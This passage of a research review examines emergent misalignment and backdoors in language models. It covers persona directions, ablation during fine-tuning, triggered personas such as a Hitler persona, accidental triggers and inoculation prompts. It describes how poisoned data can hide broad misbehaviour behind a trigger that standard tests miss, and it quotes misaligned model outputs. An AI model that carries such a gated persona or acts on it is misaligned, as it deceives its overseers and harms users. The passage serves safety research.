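where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the change in the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both solutions lower the loss by 1.2, but the general one does it with a change of length 3 and the narrow one with a change of length 4. Their efficiencies are 0.4 and 0.3. Training starts from the original weights and takes small steps downhill, so it tends to reach the more efficient solution first.

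The steering equation suggests why a narrow solution takes more to implement than a general one. The general solution adds a·v to the activations on every prompt, while a narrow one built from the same direction adds g(x)·a·v, so it must also compute the gate g(x). A dataset of bad medical advice contains only medical questions, so the gate would be open on every example and learning it would not lower the loss.

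Zhang and colleagues tested whether varying the learning rate over time could lead training to a narrow solution without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled. They looked for runs with better broad alignment at an equal or lower training loss, but the apparent differences shrank as they added evaluation questions. Every run used the same data and objective, so the experiment shows only that changing the schedule isn't enough.

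Changing the data works much better. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and tried several defences during training.

| Training on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Evil persona vector added during training | 0.2% | 29.7% |
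| 5% selected good answers mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues selected good answers from a general instruction dataset, leaving out refusals, to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. With these answers mixed into the training data, the model was as harmful on medical questions as before but almost harmless on general ones. The pattern was the same for legal advice, security advice and insecure code, although each score comes from a single run. The KL penalty is much less selective. When they used it while teaching the model algebra with swapped operator meanings, the model solved at most 1% of the problems, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty.

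So a narrow solution exists, at least in behaviour, but it may not be narrow inside the model. With good answers in the training data, learning to close the gate on ordinary questions lowers the loss, and the direction behind the gate could be the same broad one as before. In that case, we would expect models trained on diluted bad data to still misbehave on prompts resembling that data, as Dubiński and colleagues found. The standard questions can't distinguish a narrow payload from a broad payload behind a gate.

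### A persona subspace found before the training

Nadaf tested whether the broad direction already exists before any harmful fine-tuning by extracting it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open chat model, at that stage. The model first writes an answer under a neutral prompt. It then reads this answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. The answer is identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects how the prompt described the speaker. Twelve such contrasts in each subject give a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

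Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code, and found that the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.00078. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.801, so a large overlap alone is not enough to identify a persona. But the common core of the persona subspaces overlapped that of the style subspaces by only 0.182, so the two are mostly different.

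The main experiment removes the persona subspace from the residual stream on every forward pass during fine-tuning on harmful advice. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the operation is

h' = h − UUᵀh.

The intervention reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% and made its answers more coherent. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. The persona subspace also overlaps a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character. When Nadaf took that direction out of the subspace and repeated the experiment, the rate was still zero.

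Nadaf's random control is limited because it matched the number of dimensions removed but not how much the model uses them. A language model's activations are concentrated in relatively few directions, and a random subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space will usually miss most of them. Removing some other heavily used subspace might therefore also have disrupted the training.

Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning it. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of equal length produced no misaligned answers. At the highest of these strengths, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions. This is good evidence that the direction already existed in the original model and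 could be reused, because Nadaf had fixed it before making any of the fine-tuned models.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, got a similar effect in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a vector taken from a fine-tuned copy. They measured how training on insecure code had shifted the copy's activations on coding prompts, then added the average shift to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. But those benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so weaker refusal could account for much of the result. The vector was also taken after the harmful training, so it can't show what the model contained beforehand.

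### Blocking the activations and blocking the weights

Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient, which stops the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along that subspace. This barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% when those matrices were trained without this constraint.

The difference makes sense if fine-tuning redirects machinery that already exists. Suppose a matrix W writes its output Wa to the residual stream, where a is its input. If training changes both, the output changes by

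ΔW·a + W·Δa + ΔW·Δa.

Blocking the gradient along the persona subspace removes that component from the first and last terms. It does not remove it from the middle term, where the original weights write along the subspace because their input from earlier layers has changed. This is an interpretation, and the two experiments aren't fully comparable, because the activation experiment trained seven types of matrix and the gradient experiment trained only two.

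Editing the weights after the harmful training also failed. Nadaf first subtracted the persona component from the weight change caused by fine-tuning, but that component was only 0.3% of the total change. Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then used the same reckless-versus-cautious contrast to find new persona directions in the edited model. About 97% of the new directions lay inside the subspace the edit had cleared, and injecting them brought back the misbehaviour at the same strength as in the unedited model. All the edits relied on the same method of translating a direction in the activations into a change in the weights, so a better method might still work.

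The timing of the removal matters for activations too. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated text eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). A direction can therefore be necessary for the behaviour to form even if the finished model can also produce it in other ways. If an auditor removes such a direction and most of the misbehaviour remains, the payload may still have depended on that direction during training.

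A larger problem is that the intervention during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data was meant to teach, with adherence falling from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice in one subject may itself be part of the disposition that the subspace represents, and acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. One independent researcher ran all of these experiments on a single model. Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment in a different Qwen model. Nadaf replies that their internal evidence was correlational, since they compared successive training checkpoints without intervening on any direction.

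The evidence for the inference account is mixed. In its favour, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code written for teaching, in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, and a step on ordinary chat data pointed towards misalignment more than either. The finished models didn't reproduce the original contrast either. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

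The two accounts also differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. If the model treats the answers as evidence about the speaker, harmful answers across several subjects should be stronger evidence than harmful answers in one. Nadaf found that training on four subjects together raised the probability of misaligned answers more than merging four separately trained adapters did. That result reversed on a measure that also counted changes in the probability of good answers. When a grading model judged actual replies, the four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-subject models 15.4% on average, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Nadaf interprets the results as support for inference about the speaker, in addition to a general drift that any fine-tuning causes. The causal experiments are much stronger evidence for an existing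 direction than for this explanation of why training finds it.

### Keeping the narrow skill

Other experiments have prevented broad misalignment while still teaching the model the task. Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They use an SAE or the main axes of variation in the activations to find directions that represent unwanted concepts. They project those directions out throughout fine-tuning, then evaluate the model without the projection. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises Casademunt and colleagues' results as a roughly tenfold fall in misalignment from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about a sixfold fall in a Mistral model.

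Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while blocking a single direction, the average difference between a misaligned model's bad and good answers. The model's coherent prose answers were misaligned 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction. This reduction is modest, but it appeared in all three training runs. The model mostly kept the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code in 8.0% of cases, against 10.4% for the control. Nadaf's model lost its narrow behaviour, perhaps because reckless advice is harder to separate from a bad character than insecure code is.

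In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned weights before fine-tuning. They scored each weight W by W·∂L/∂W, where L is the loss on examples of the bad behaviour. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the behaviour less probable. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. For emergent misalignment, they scored the weights on answers from a model already fine-tuned on the narrow data, then pruned the original model and fine-tuned it on that data. The pruned model still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned elsewhere than it did without pruning. Pruning weights found with one kind of bad data usually also reduced the misalignment caused by another.

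This result is evidence for shared machinery, and the method behind it doesn't involve searching for a persona direction. It also suggests that weight edits can work if they are made before the harmful training and target the right weights. Orgad and colleagues say the pruned weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights couldn't write.

Subtracting a persona direction during training can make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt trained every weight of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time. When they subtracted the persona direction throughout training, the rate rose to 49.7%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Subtracting random directions didn't have this effect, and the pattern held in three runs at each size.

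Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let c be the model's own position along the persona direction, and suppose fitting the bad advice requires a total of t. If the researcher subtracts α during training, the model has to reach c = t + α, so it is further along the direction than usual once the subtraction stops. If the researcher adds α, the model only needs c = t − α, which is why adding an evil vector during training reduced misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. A projection sets the total to zero whatever c is, so changing c does not help the model fit the advice.

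Even with a projection, a model can still become misaligned in other ways. Nadaf notes that in earlier work by others, a softer penalty on misalignment latents suppressed misalignment at first, but the misalignment re-emerged in a second pass through the data.

### Transplants and the choice of training method

If fine-tuning strengthens something that models already have from pretraining, a direction from one fine-tuned model should also work in a related model that never had that fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by taking a misalignment direction from a chat model trained on insecure code and adding it to the base model. They also made the reverse transfer between the two lineages. The transplanted direction produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. On twenty questions not used to find the direction, the rate in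 the base model was 6.3%, against 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with no intervention. These effects are small, but they can't come from harmful training in the recipient.

They also built a persona vector from the original chat model by prompting it to be evil. Adding this vector to that model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%, at a strength where the direction from the insecure-code model had no effect. But removing the vector from a model trained on bad medical advice didn't improve its behaviour, while removing that model's own misalignment direction cut the rate from about 21% to 10%. An evil direction that exists before fine-tuning can therefore cause misalignment even if fine-tuning didn't use it. To support the claim that training reused a direction, adding it to the original model must cause misalignment and removing the same direction from the fine-tuned model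 must reduce it, as in Nadaf's experiments.

The other main finding is that reuse depends on the training method. LoRA, a common method that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, trains an adapter that adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions it can use. After rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, gave 0.3% with the same data, although the model did learn to write insecure code. The LoRA updates were 3.7 times as concentrated along the misalignment direction as expected by chance, while the full fine-tuning updates were only 1.4 times as concentrated.

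Within LoRA, misalignment fell as the rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt infer that a low-capacity update reuses the persona because it can't fit a special routine for insecure code, whereas full fine-tuning can. They found no sign that full fine-tuning reuses the persona early on and drops it later. Misalignment was already near zero at step 11 of 750 and stayed there.

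Researchers tested whether the persona was an easy way to fit the data by measuring how the training loss changes when the activations move along the persona's direction. At the start of training on insecure code, the slope was −0.52, so the move lowered the loss. By the end of full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so the move had almost no effect. However, the starting slope for *secure* code was −0.37, so more than two thirds of the apparent benefit was unrelated to the code being harmful.

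Bad medical advice caused widespread misalignment under both methods, 25.1% with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. So more capacity makes a dedicated solution possible, but training doesn't always produce it. Drake and Eberstadt think the deciding factor is how close the task is to broad misalignment, though their direct measurements of that distance only weakly distinguished between tasks. The evidence for the contrast between the methods is also limited, since it comes from the Qwen2.5 family. One of the five LoRA runs on the chat model showed no broad misalignment, and smaller models showed little at any rank.

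### A bad role in more places, or worse behaviour in every role

Strengthening a persona could mean two different things. Write the chance of a bad answer to a prompt x as

P(bad | x) = π₁(x)b₁(x) + π₂(x)b₂(x) + … ,

where each π is the chance that the prompt calls up a certain role and each b is the chance that the role behaves badly. Role miscasting raises the π of a bad role, so that it appears in contexts where the assistant would normally answer. Persona corruption raises the b's, so that every role behaves worse, including the assistant.

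Miscasting and corruption can't be told apart by the misalignment rate, because both can raise it by the same amount. Suppose the assistant gives 99% of the answers and misbehaves in 0.1% of them, while a villain gives the other 1% and misbehaves in 50% of them. The overall rate is about 0.6%. It rises to about 10% if miscasting increases the villain's share of answers to 20%, or if corruption instead makes the assistant misbehave in 10% of its answers.

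GPT-4o recovered when OpenAI strengthened its assistant latent, which fits miscasting because it suggests that the good role was still available. In Weckauff and colleagues' experiments, models gave harmful advice while describing themselves as aligned, which looks more like corruption of the assistant. Both could happen at once. Asking a fine-tuned model to play various roles and counting the bad answers may not separate them, because the instruction to play a role is part of the context and can change both how the role behaves and which role answers.

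A stealthy backdoor leaves behaviour on ordinary prompts unchanged, so the roles those prompts call up can't have become much worse. If the backdoor's payload is a persona, the simplest possibility is that the model takes on a bad role it could already play, but only when the trigger is present. A role-play prompt or a jailbreak might then call up the same role without the trigger.

### What changes when the data contains a trigger

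Unlike a dataset of bad advice, a poisoned dataset contains ordinary prompts with good answers as well as triggered prompts with bad ones, so a model that misbehaves everywhere fits it poorly. A gate that limits the bad answers to triggered prompts therefore lowers the loss, which it would not do in ordinary emergent misalignment. The model has to learn this gate whatever the payload is, but training can connect it to a direction that already exists or build something specific to the task. When the existing direction makes the bad answers more probable, reusing it requires less new learning, and the experiments on ungated misalignment suggest that training will often reuse it.

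Training on good answers to ordinary prompts teaches the model to behave well when the trigger is absent, but not how to behave on other subjects when it is present. If every triggered example in a dataset is a coding task, a persona that only writes insecure code and one that also gives dangerous medical advice fit the data equally well. It is therefore reasonable to expect by default that a model trained on a harmful payload of this kind will misbehave broadly when triggered, even if it passes every test without the trigger.

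Training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour doesn't always cause broad misalignment. Full fine-tuning on insecure code taught Qwen2.5-32B the narrow skill with almost no broad misalignment, and a backdoor trained that way might be just as narrow. An attacker could also add prompts on other subjects that contain the trigger but are paired with good answers. These would limit broad misalignment when the trigger is present, as Kaczér and colleagues' selected answers did in training without a trigger.

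Suppressing the ungated behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the direction has lost its influence. When Nadaf gave one of the edited models a prompt that worked like a trigger, its preference for misaligned answers rose past the threshold for a return of the behaviour, though this was a single test at a single strength. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions and tested models with no planted trigger. The range of evil scores for a question was on average 52 to 74 points wide on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. So text that nobody chose as a trigger can strengthen or weaken a model's misbehaviour, and a test that uses only one wording of each question can miss this.

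## Behavioural tests of personas behind a trigger

Researchers can add a trigger to questions on other subjects, such as money or marriage, to test whether it activates only the trained behaviour or a whole persona.

The attack success rate, which is how often a model misbehaves when the trigger is present, is not enough to show that the misbehaviour depends on the trigger, because the model may have learned to misbehave on every prompt. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which is about models that researchers deliberately give some behaviour to study it, therefore also measures how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. To test for a persona behind the trigger, researchers need both rates on subjects that the triggered training examples did not cover.

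### Tags on insecure code

In their original work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues ran such a test on a model trained on insecure code with a deployment tag as the trigger. The model appeared aligned unless the tag was in the prompt, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* by Tennant, Timm and colleagues.

Tennant and colleagues tried a version with two tags and less data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 3,000 examples of insecure code marked ALPHA and 3,000 of secure code marked BETA, then asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. With the ALPHA tag, it described a single global state with itself as supreme leader, a ban on dissent and a cult of personality. With the BETA tag, it talked about human rights and sustainability. The training data was all code, so if ALPHA had only triggered security holes, the model would not have given the first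 answer. With ALPHA, the model also gave some false answers to factual questions and some sinister descriptions of its own goals, but both effects were small. This was a week-long student project, and in its untagged replication of the original experiment, only about 6% of answers were misaligned.

*Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) extended the study of backdoors and emergent misalignment to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

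### A character from ninety harmless answers

Insecure code is already harmful, so a model trained to write it might generalise to other harmful acts without representing any particular person. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025 by Betley and a partly different group, describes a case where the triggered examples were harmless. Dubiński and colleagues, who reused the dataset, report that it contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions includes an instruction to put the answer in a distinctive format.

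GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well. When the formatting instruction is present, it acts like Hitler and becomes broadly misaligned. In the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained for comparison, 31% of answers to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler" when the instruction was present, and 11% of answers to the standard open-ended questions were misaligned.

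Memorising the 90 answers would be enough to fit this data, but it would not affect how the model answers questions about power or gender roles. Knowledge about Hitler connects a taste for Wagner to those questions, and the model must have learned it in pretraining. The payload therefore almost certainly reuses knowledge. It is less clear that it also reuses a general persona direction like the toxic persona latent, since a model could represent one historical figure in other ways.

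### Triggers that nobody planted

The formatting instruction was a deliberate trigger, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that similar triggers can form by accident when a dataset contains both good and bad examples. In their first experiment, the bad examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the good ones were normal recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned recipes and wrote a fishing or sea-related version of each standard question.

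The models gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions at any of these shares. But when GPT-4o had trained on 20% poisoned recipes, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. These rates are low, and the questions share a theme with the training data, but a request for money-making ideas isn't a request for a recipe, so the misbehaviour had spread beyond the trained act. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the training had not damaged it generally.

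The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, with directions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The questions were unrelated to programming.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
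| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. A developer could therefore train on this 90% mixture and see almost nothing wrong on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

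Some individual questions gave odd results that don't show in the averages. When the coding prompt was present and the user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. This was probably not noise, because the researchers trained six models at each of three key shares and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. The payload may be a blend whose proportions change with the data, as the comparisons of fine-tuned GPT-4o models suggested. If more bad data only strengthened a single direction, the answers to all the questions should get worse together.

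Good examples aren't necessary for a partial gate. When GPT-4o trains on insecure code alone, its rate of misaligned answers rises from 20% to 65% if the prompts evoke a coding context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has an unconditional effect and a conditional one, and that the good examples mostly remove the first. In the steering equation this would be

h' = h + [u + c·g(x)]·v,

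where u is the strength added on every prompt and c is the extra strength when the cue is present. The equation assumes that both effects run along the same direction v, which these experiments can't establish.

Training on good data afterwards left much less misbehaviour. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. Most of these answers were to two of the eight questions. The pattern can be much stronger in a more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that became misaligned by learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted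 as an agent.

### A gate learned without good examples

When training data includes good examples without the trigger, it encourages a model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice with no good examples. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to respond inside start and end tags, and every answer did so.

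| Harmful advice in training | Misaligned answers without the instruction | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Sport | 1.25–2.5% | 8.75–26.25% |
| Finance | 6.25–16.25% | 21.25–40.0% |

Adding good medical advice without tags made little difference. Across the three models, 0.2–0.5% of answers were misaligned without the instruction and 11.8–21.8% with it. The models therefore learned to make misalignment depend on the instruction, although this did not lower the training loss.

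Saxena leaves the mechanism open, but simple arithmetic offers one possibility. Suppose that the cue activates a feature of strength k, which is zero when the cue is absent, and that training adjusts two numbers: u, a shift added on every prompt, and c, which multiplies the cue feature. The total shift on a training example is then u + kc. If fitting the harmful answers requires a total of t, any split between the two parts will do, because the cue is always there. But gradient descent changes c by k times as much as u at each step, so if both start at zero, they end at

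u = t / (1 + k²) and c = kt / (1 + k²).

With k = 3, a prompt without the cue gets only 10% of the shift, which may be too little to notice. When Nadaf steered a model along a persona subspace, the model gave almost no misaligned answers at low steering strengths but many at high ones.

On this account, any conspicuous text that appears throughout the training data can become part of a trigger. A tag is easier to leave out of a test than the subject of the data, but the subject could also become part of the trigger. That would help explain why emergently misaligned models tend to behave worse on prompts that resemble their training examples.

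Saxena also reworded the trigger. In Qwen2.5 14B, the original formatting instruction produced 21.8% misaligned answers and two rewordings produced 11.2% and 10.0%. Another model learned to give harmful answers when told to start with "it looks like a duck". Its rate was 17.5% with that phrase, 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck" and 15.0% with "it's probably a duck". Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the trigger. Reworded triggers did still work, but the experiments can't separate meaning from shared words, because both rewordings of the formatting instruction named the same tags as the original and all the duck phrases contained the word "duck". The opening words of the answer may also be part of the cue, since every harmful answer in training began with the tag or the phrase.

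These models were trained with rank-32 adapters, and Saxena says that testing full fine-tuning is essential. The misbehaviour might be narrower with full fine-tuning, as it was in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code models.

### A default line as a cue

An independent researcher may have found an accidental gate of this kind in August 2026. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the 10,000 harmless conversations that Dubiński's team had used as a remedy, expecting a well-behaved control model. But Qwen's software had automatically added its default system prompt, which starts with "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", to every training example. The researcher compared the model's behaviour with and without this line.

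On 26 questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 4.99% of the time with the line and 2.08% without it. The original model gave none in either condition. The difference was 4.16 and 3.68 percentage points in two more training runs, so it wasn't limited to one run.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. The scoring left out incoherent answers, which made up about 17% of answers with the identity line and 3% without it. With those answers counted, the rates were 3.54% and 1.85% respectively. Nearly all of the effect came from 18 questions the researcher had written, such as whether to borrow on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock. On the eight standard questions, the average gap was 0.04 points. Three questions accounted for 47% of the overall effect.

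The cue also seems to have made Qwen less cautious rather than activated a malicious character. In the researcher's main example, the model recommended borrowing to invest if the stock already made up most of the user's portfolio, in a casual tone unlike Qwen's usual lists of warnings. One possible explanation is that the conversations were not entirely harmless, because only their final replies were new and the earlier ones came from an older dataset with some mildly harmful answers. Another is that the fine-tuning eroded Qwen's original safety training.

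### Prompts that explain the behaviour away

In inoculation prompting, developers deliberately use a constant cue. During fine-tuning, they add a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they leave it out when people use the model. The idea is that the model's default character has less reason to change if the prompt already explains the bad answers. In the arithmetic above, the prompt takes up most of the shift, so the defence works by making the bad behaviour depend on the prompt.

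Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the inoculation prompt. The models behaved well with no system prompt, but "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made them misaligned, as did an instruction to be direct and honest. A prompt encouraging political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. None of these prompts made the original GPT-4.1 or a model trained on secure code misbehave. The misbehaviour could therefore be triggered by prompts that shared little with the inoculation prompt beyond describing what kind of assistant the model was.

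They also tried to suppress the Hitler persona by adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Nine of ten models then rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the formatting instruction appeared without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt added back, the models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, although it means the opposite of the original prompt. Nothing unusual happened without the formatting instruction, so triggering the persona required both that instruction and a system prompt.

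A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a famous twentieth-century person might, completely removed the claims to be Hitler, and only very similar prompts restored them. How closely a prompt must match the trigger to bring out the behaviour can therefore depend on the wording used in training, and nobody can yet predict this well.

The results from the Hitler models also make it harder to say that a trigger switches on a whole character. With the inoculation prompt restored, the models gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 13% of the standard questions, compared with 6% without a system prompt. The 13% figure may be low just because the standard questions offer few opportunities to act like Hitler. But Weckauff and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour and self-description do not always match, which suggests that a trigger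 can activate some parts of a character more strongly than others.

The rate of misaligned answers also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt asking for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, the same prompt later produced misaligned answers to 21.6% of the standard questions. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with similar wording no longer had any effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on another model's answers. After training on answers it had written itself with reasoning switched on, the rate was 6.3% if the reasoning was removed before training and 3.1% if it was included.

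This may be because the prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour when the answers are the model's own, so the model has to shift less to fit them. Consistent with this, Dubiński and colleagues found more conditional misalignment when the training answers were less probable under the model. Training a model on its own answers isn't a dependable defence, though, since Qwen3-32B benefited little from it.

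### Measuring the persona with and without the trigger

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a model's character from what it wrote. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, also measured a persona direction with and without the trigger. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary health, career and car questions as an assistant that was evil, sycophantic or hallucinating (confidently making things up). For each character, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 500 in-character answers to prompts with a trigger and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The triggers included "persona: evil", "SUDO" and other rare words.

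They measured each trait with a grading model that assigns probabilities to whole-number scores from 0 to 100. If pₛ is the probability of score s, the trait expression score is

TES = (sum of s·pₛ) / (sum of pₛ).

In tests on health questions, the trigger sharply raised the score for the trained trait and left the other two low. Without the trigger, all the scores stayed near their original levels. These results show that a trigger can select one character from several, but they are weak evidence that it brings out more than the model was trained to do. In one of the evil training examples, the assistant responds to a question about ankle pain by delighting in "your body's betrayal", so a model that only reproduced such answers would score highly.

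A jailbreak test used 100 malicious requests that went well beyond the health questions in training. The researchers combined the trigger with a prompt that suited the character. The evil Llama and Qwen models provided usable harmful content in 89% and 95% of cases, and refused at least 95% of requests without the trigger. The hallucinating models provided it nearly as often, in 82% and 88% of cases, although their character makes up facts and isn't malicious. The sycophantic models did so in 58% and 44% of cases. An evil persona therefore can't be the whole explanation, and weaker refusals may account for much of the result.

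For the internal measurement, Su and colleagues built a vector for evil using the prompting method of Chen and colleagues, and calculated how far the model's activations lay along it:

projection = h̄·v / ‖v‖,

where h̄ is the average activation over the response and v is the evil vector. In the backdoored Qwen model, the projection was near its baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it. Larger projections also went with higher scores for evil. Prompts that successfully jailbroke a model trained to be evil without any trigger moved its activations the same way. This is what the reuse hypothesis predicts if v is the evil vector and the trigger opens the gate.

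The problem is that h̄ comes from the response. A model processes each word it has written before choosing the next, so its activations will look evil while it is writing evil text, whatever the cause. A dedicated payload that wrote villainous answers could therefore produce the same rise. A better measurement would use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Another option is to keep the answer fixed, as Nadaf did when extracting the persona subspace, and run the model over it with and without the trigger. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and did not test whether removing the vector stops the triggered behaviour.

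The researcher who studied the identity line also tried to read the model's disposition from its activations, using a network trained to describe activations in words. In blind scoring, the identity line made these descriptions more "person-like" but did not reliably change their scores for harm or attitudes to risk. The test was unlikely to detect misalignment because almost none of the randomly chosen responses were misaligned.

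A follow-up compared misaligned and aligned answers, all given with the identity line present. At the eighth token of the answer, scores for ignoring constraints, accepting risk and likely harm separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84. These scores are a promising way to detect a bad answer early, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the identity line, because it was present in both groups and the model had already begun to answer.

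Few studies have measured persona directions both with and without a trigger, and neither of the two discussed here tested whether the triggered behaviour depends on those directions. The stronger causal experiments, such as Nadaf's, used models that were misaligned without a planted trigger.

### How far breadth counts as evidence

Misbehaviour that goes beyond the training examples, such as plans for world government, is good evidence against a dedicated payload, because we wouldn't expect a routine that serves only the trained act to produce it. Narrow misbehaviour doesn't show that a payload is dedicated, though, since some reused directions, such as the one for French, also have narrow effects.

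Even if a dedicated payload is ruled out, there are other possible explanations besides a shared persona direction. Backdoor training might create a new direction that affects many subjects. It might connect the trigger to several existing directions, such as those for harm, sarcasm and self-description, that happen to be useful together. Or the trigger might weaken the assistant persona or the tendency to refuse, which would produce bad answers without the model adopting a villainous persona. This last explanation still involves reuse, since the trigger acts on something the model already had. The careless advice from the identity-line model and the high success rate of the hallucinating models both fit it fairly well.

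Costa and Vicente propose another possible explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. This fits triggered misbehaviour less well than misbehaviour that needs no trigger. GPT-4o trained on poisoned fish recipes showed no misalignment on the generic questions and no loss on TruthfulQA, so any damage would have to appear only when the trigger was present. Models that call themselves Hitler nearly every time also don't seem to struggle to maintain a character, even if they express it unevenly.

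The Hitler experiment is the best behavioural evidence for reuse because the misbehaviour is both specific and absent from the training examples. The insecure-code experiments support reuse less directly, since a newly learned tendency to do harm could also spread to other subjects. Neither kind of test can show where in the network recognition of the trigger leads to misbehaviour, or whether two triggers that produce similar villainous personas use the same direction in the model's activations. A researcher could test for a shared direction by finding it in the model before backdoor training, checking whether each trigger activates it before the first word of the answer, and then removing it while the trigger is present. If the misbehaviour depends on that direction, removing it should sharply reduce the broad misbehaviour even though the model still recognises the trigger.

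## Tracing the circuit of one planted trigger

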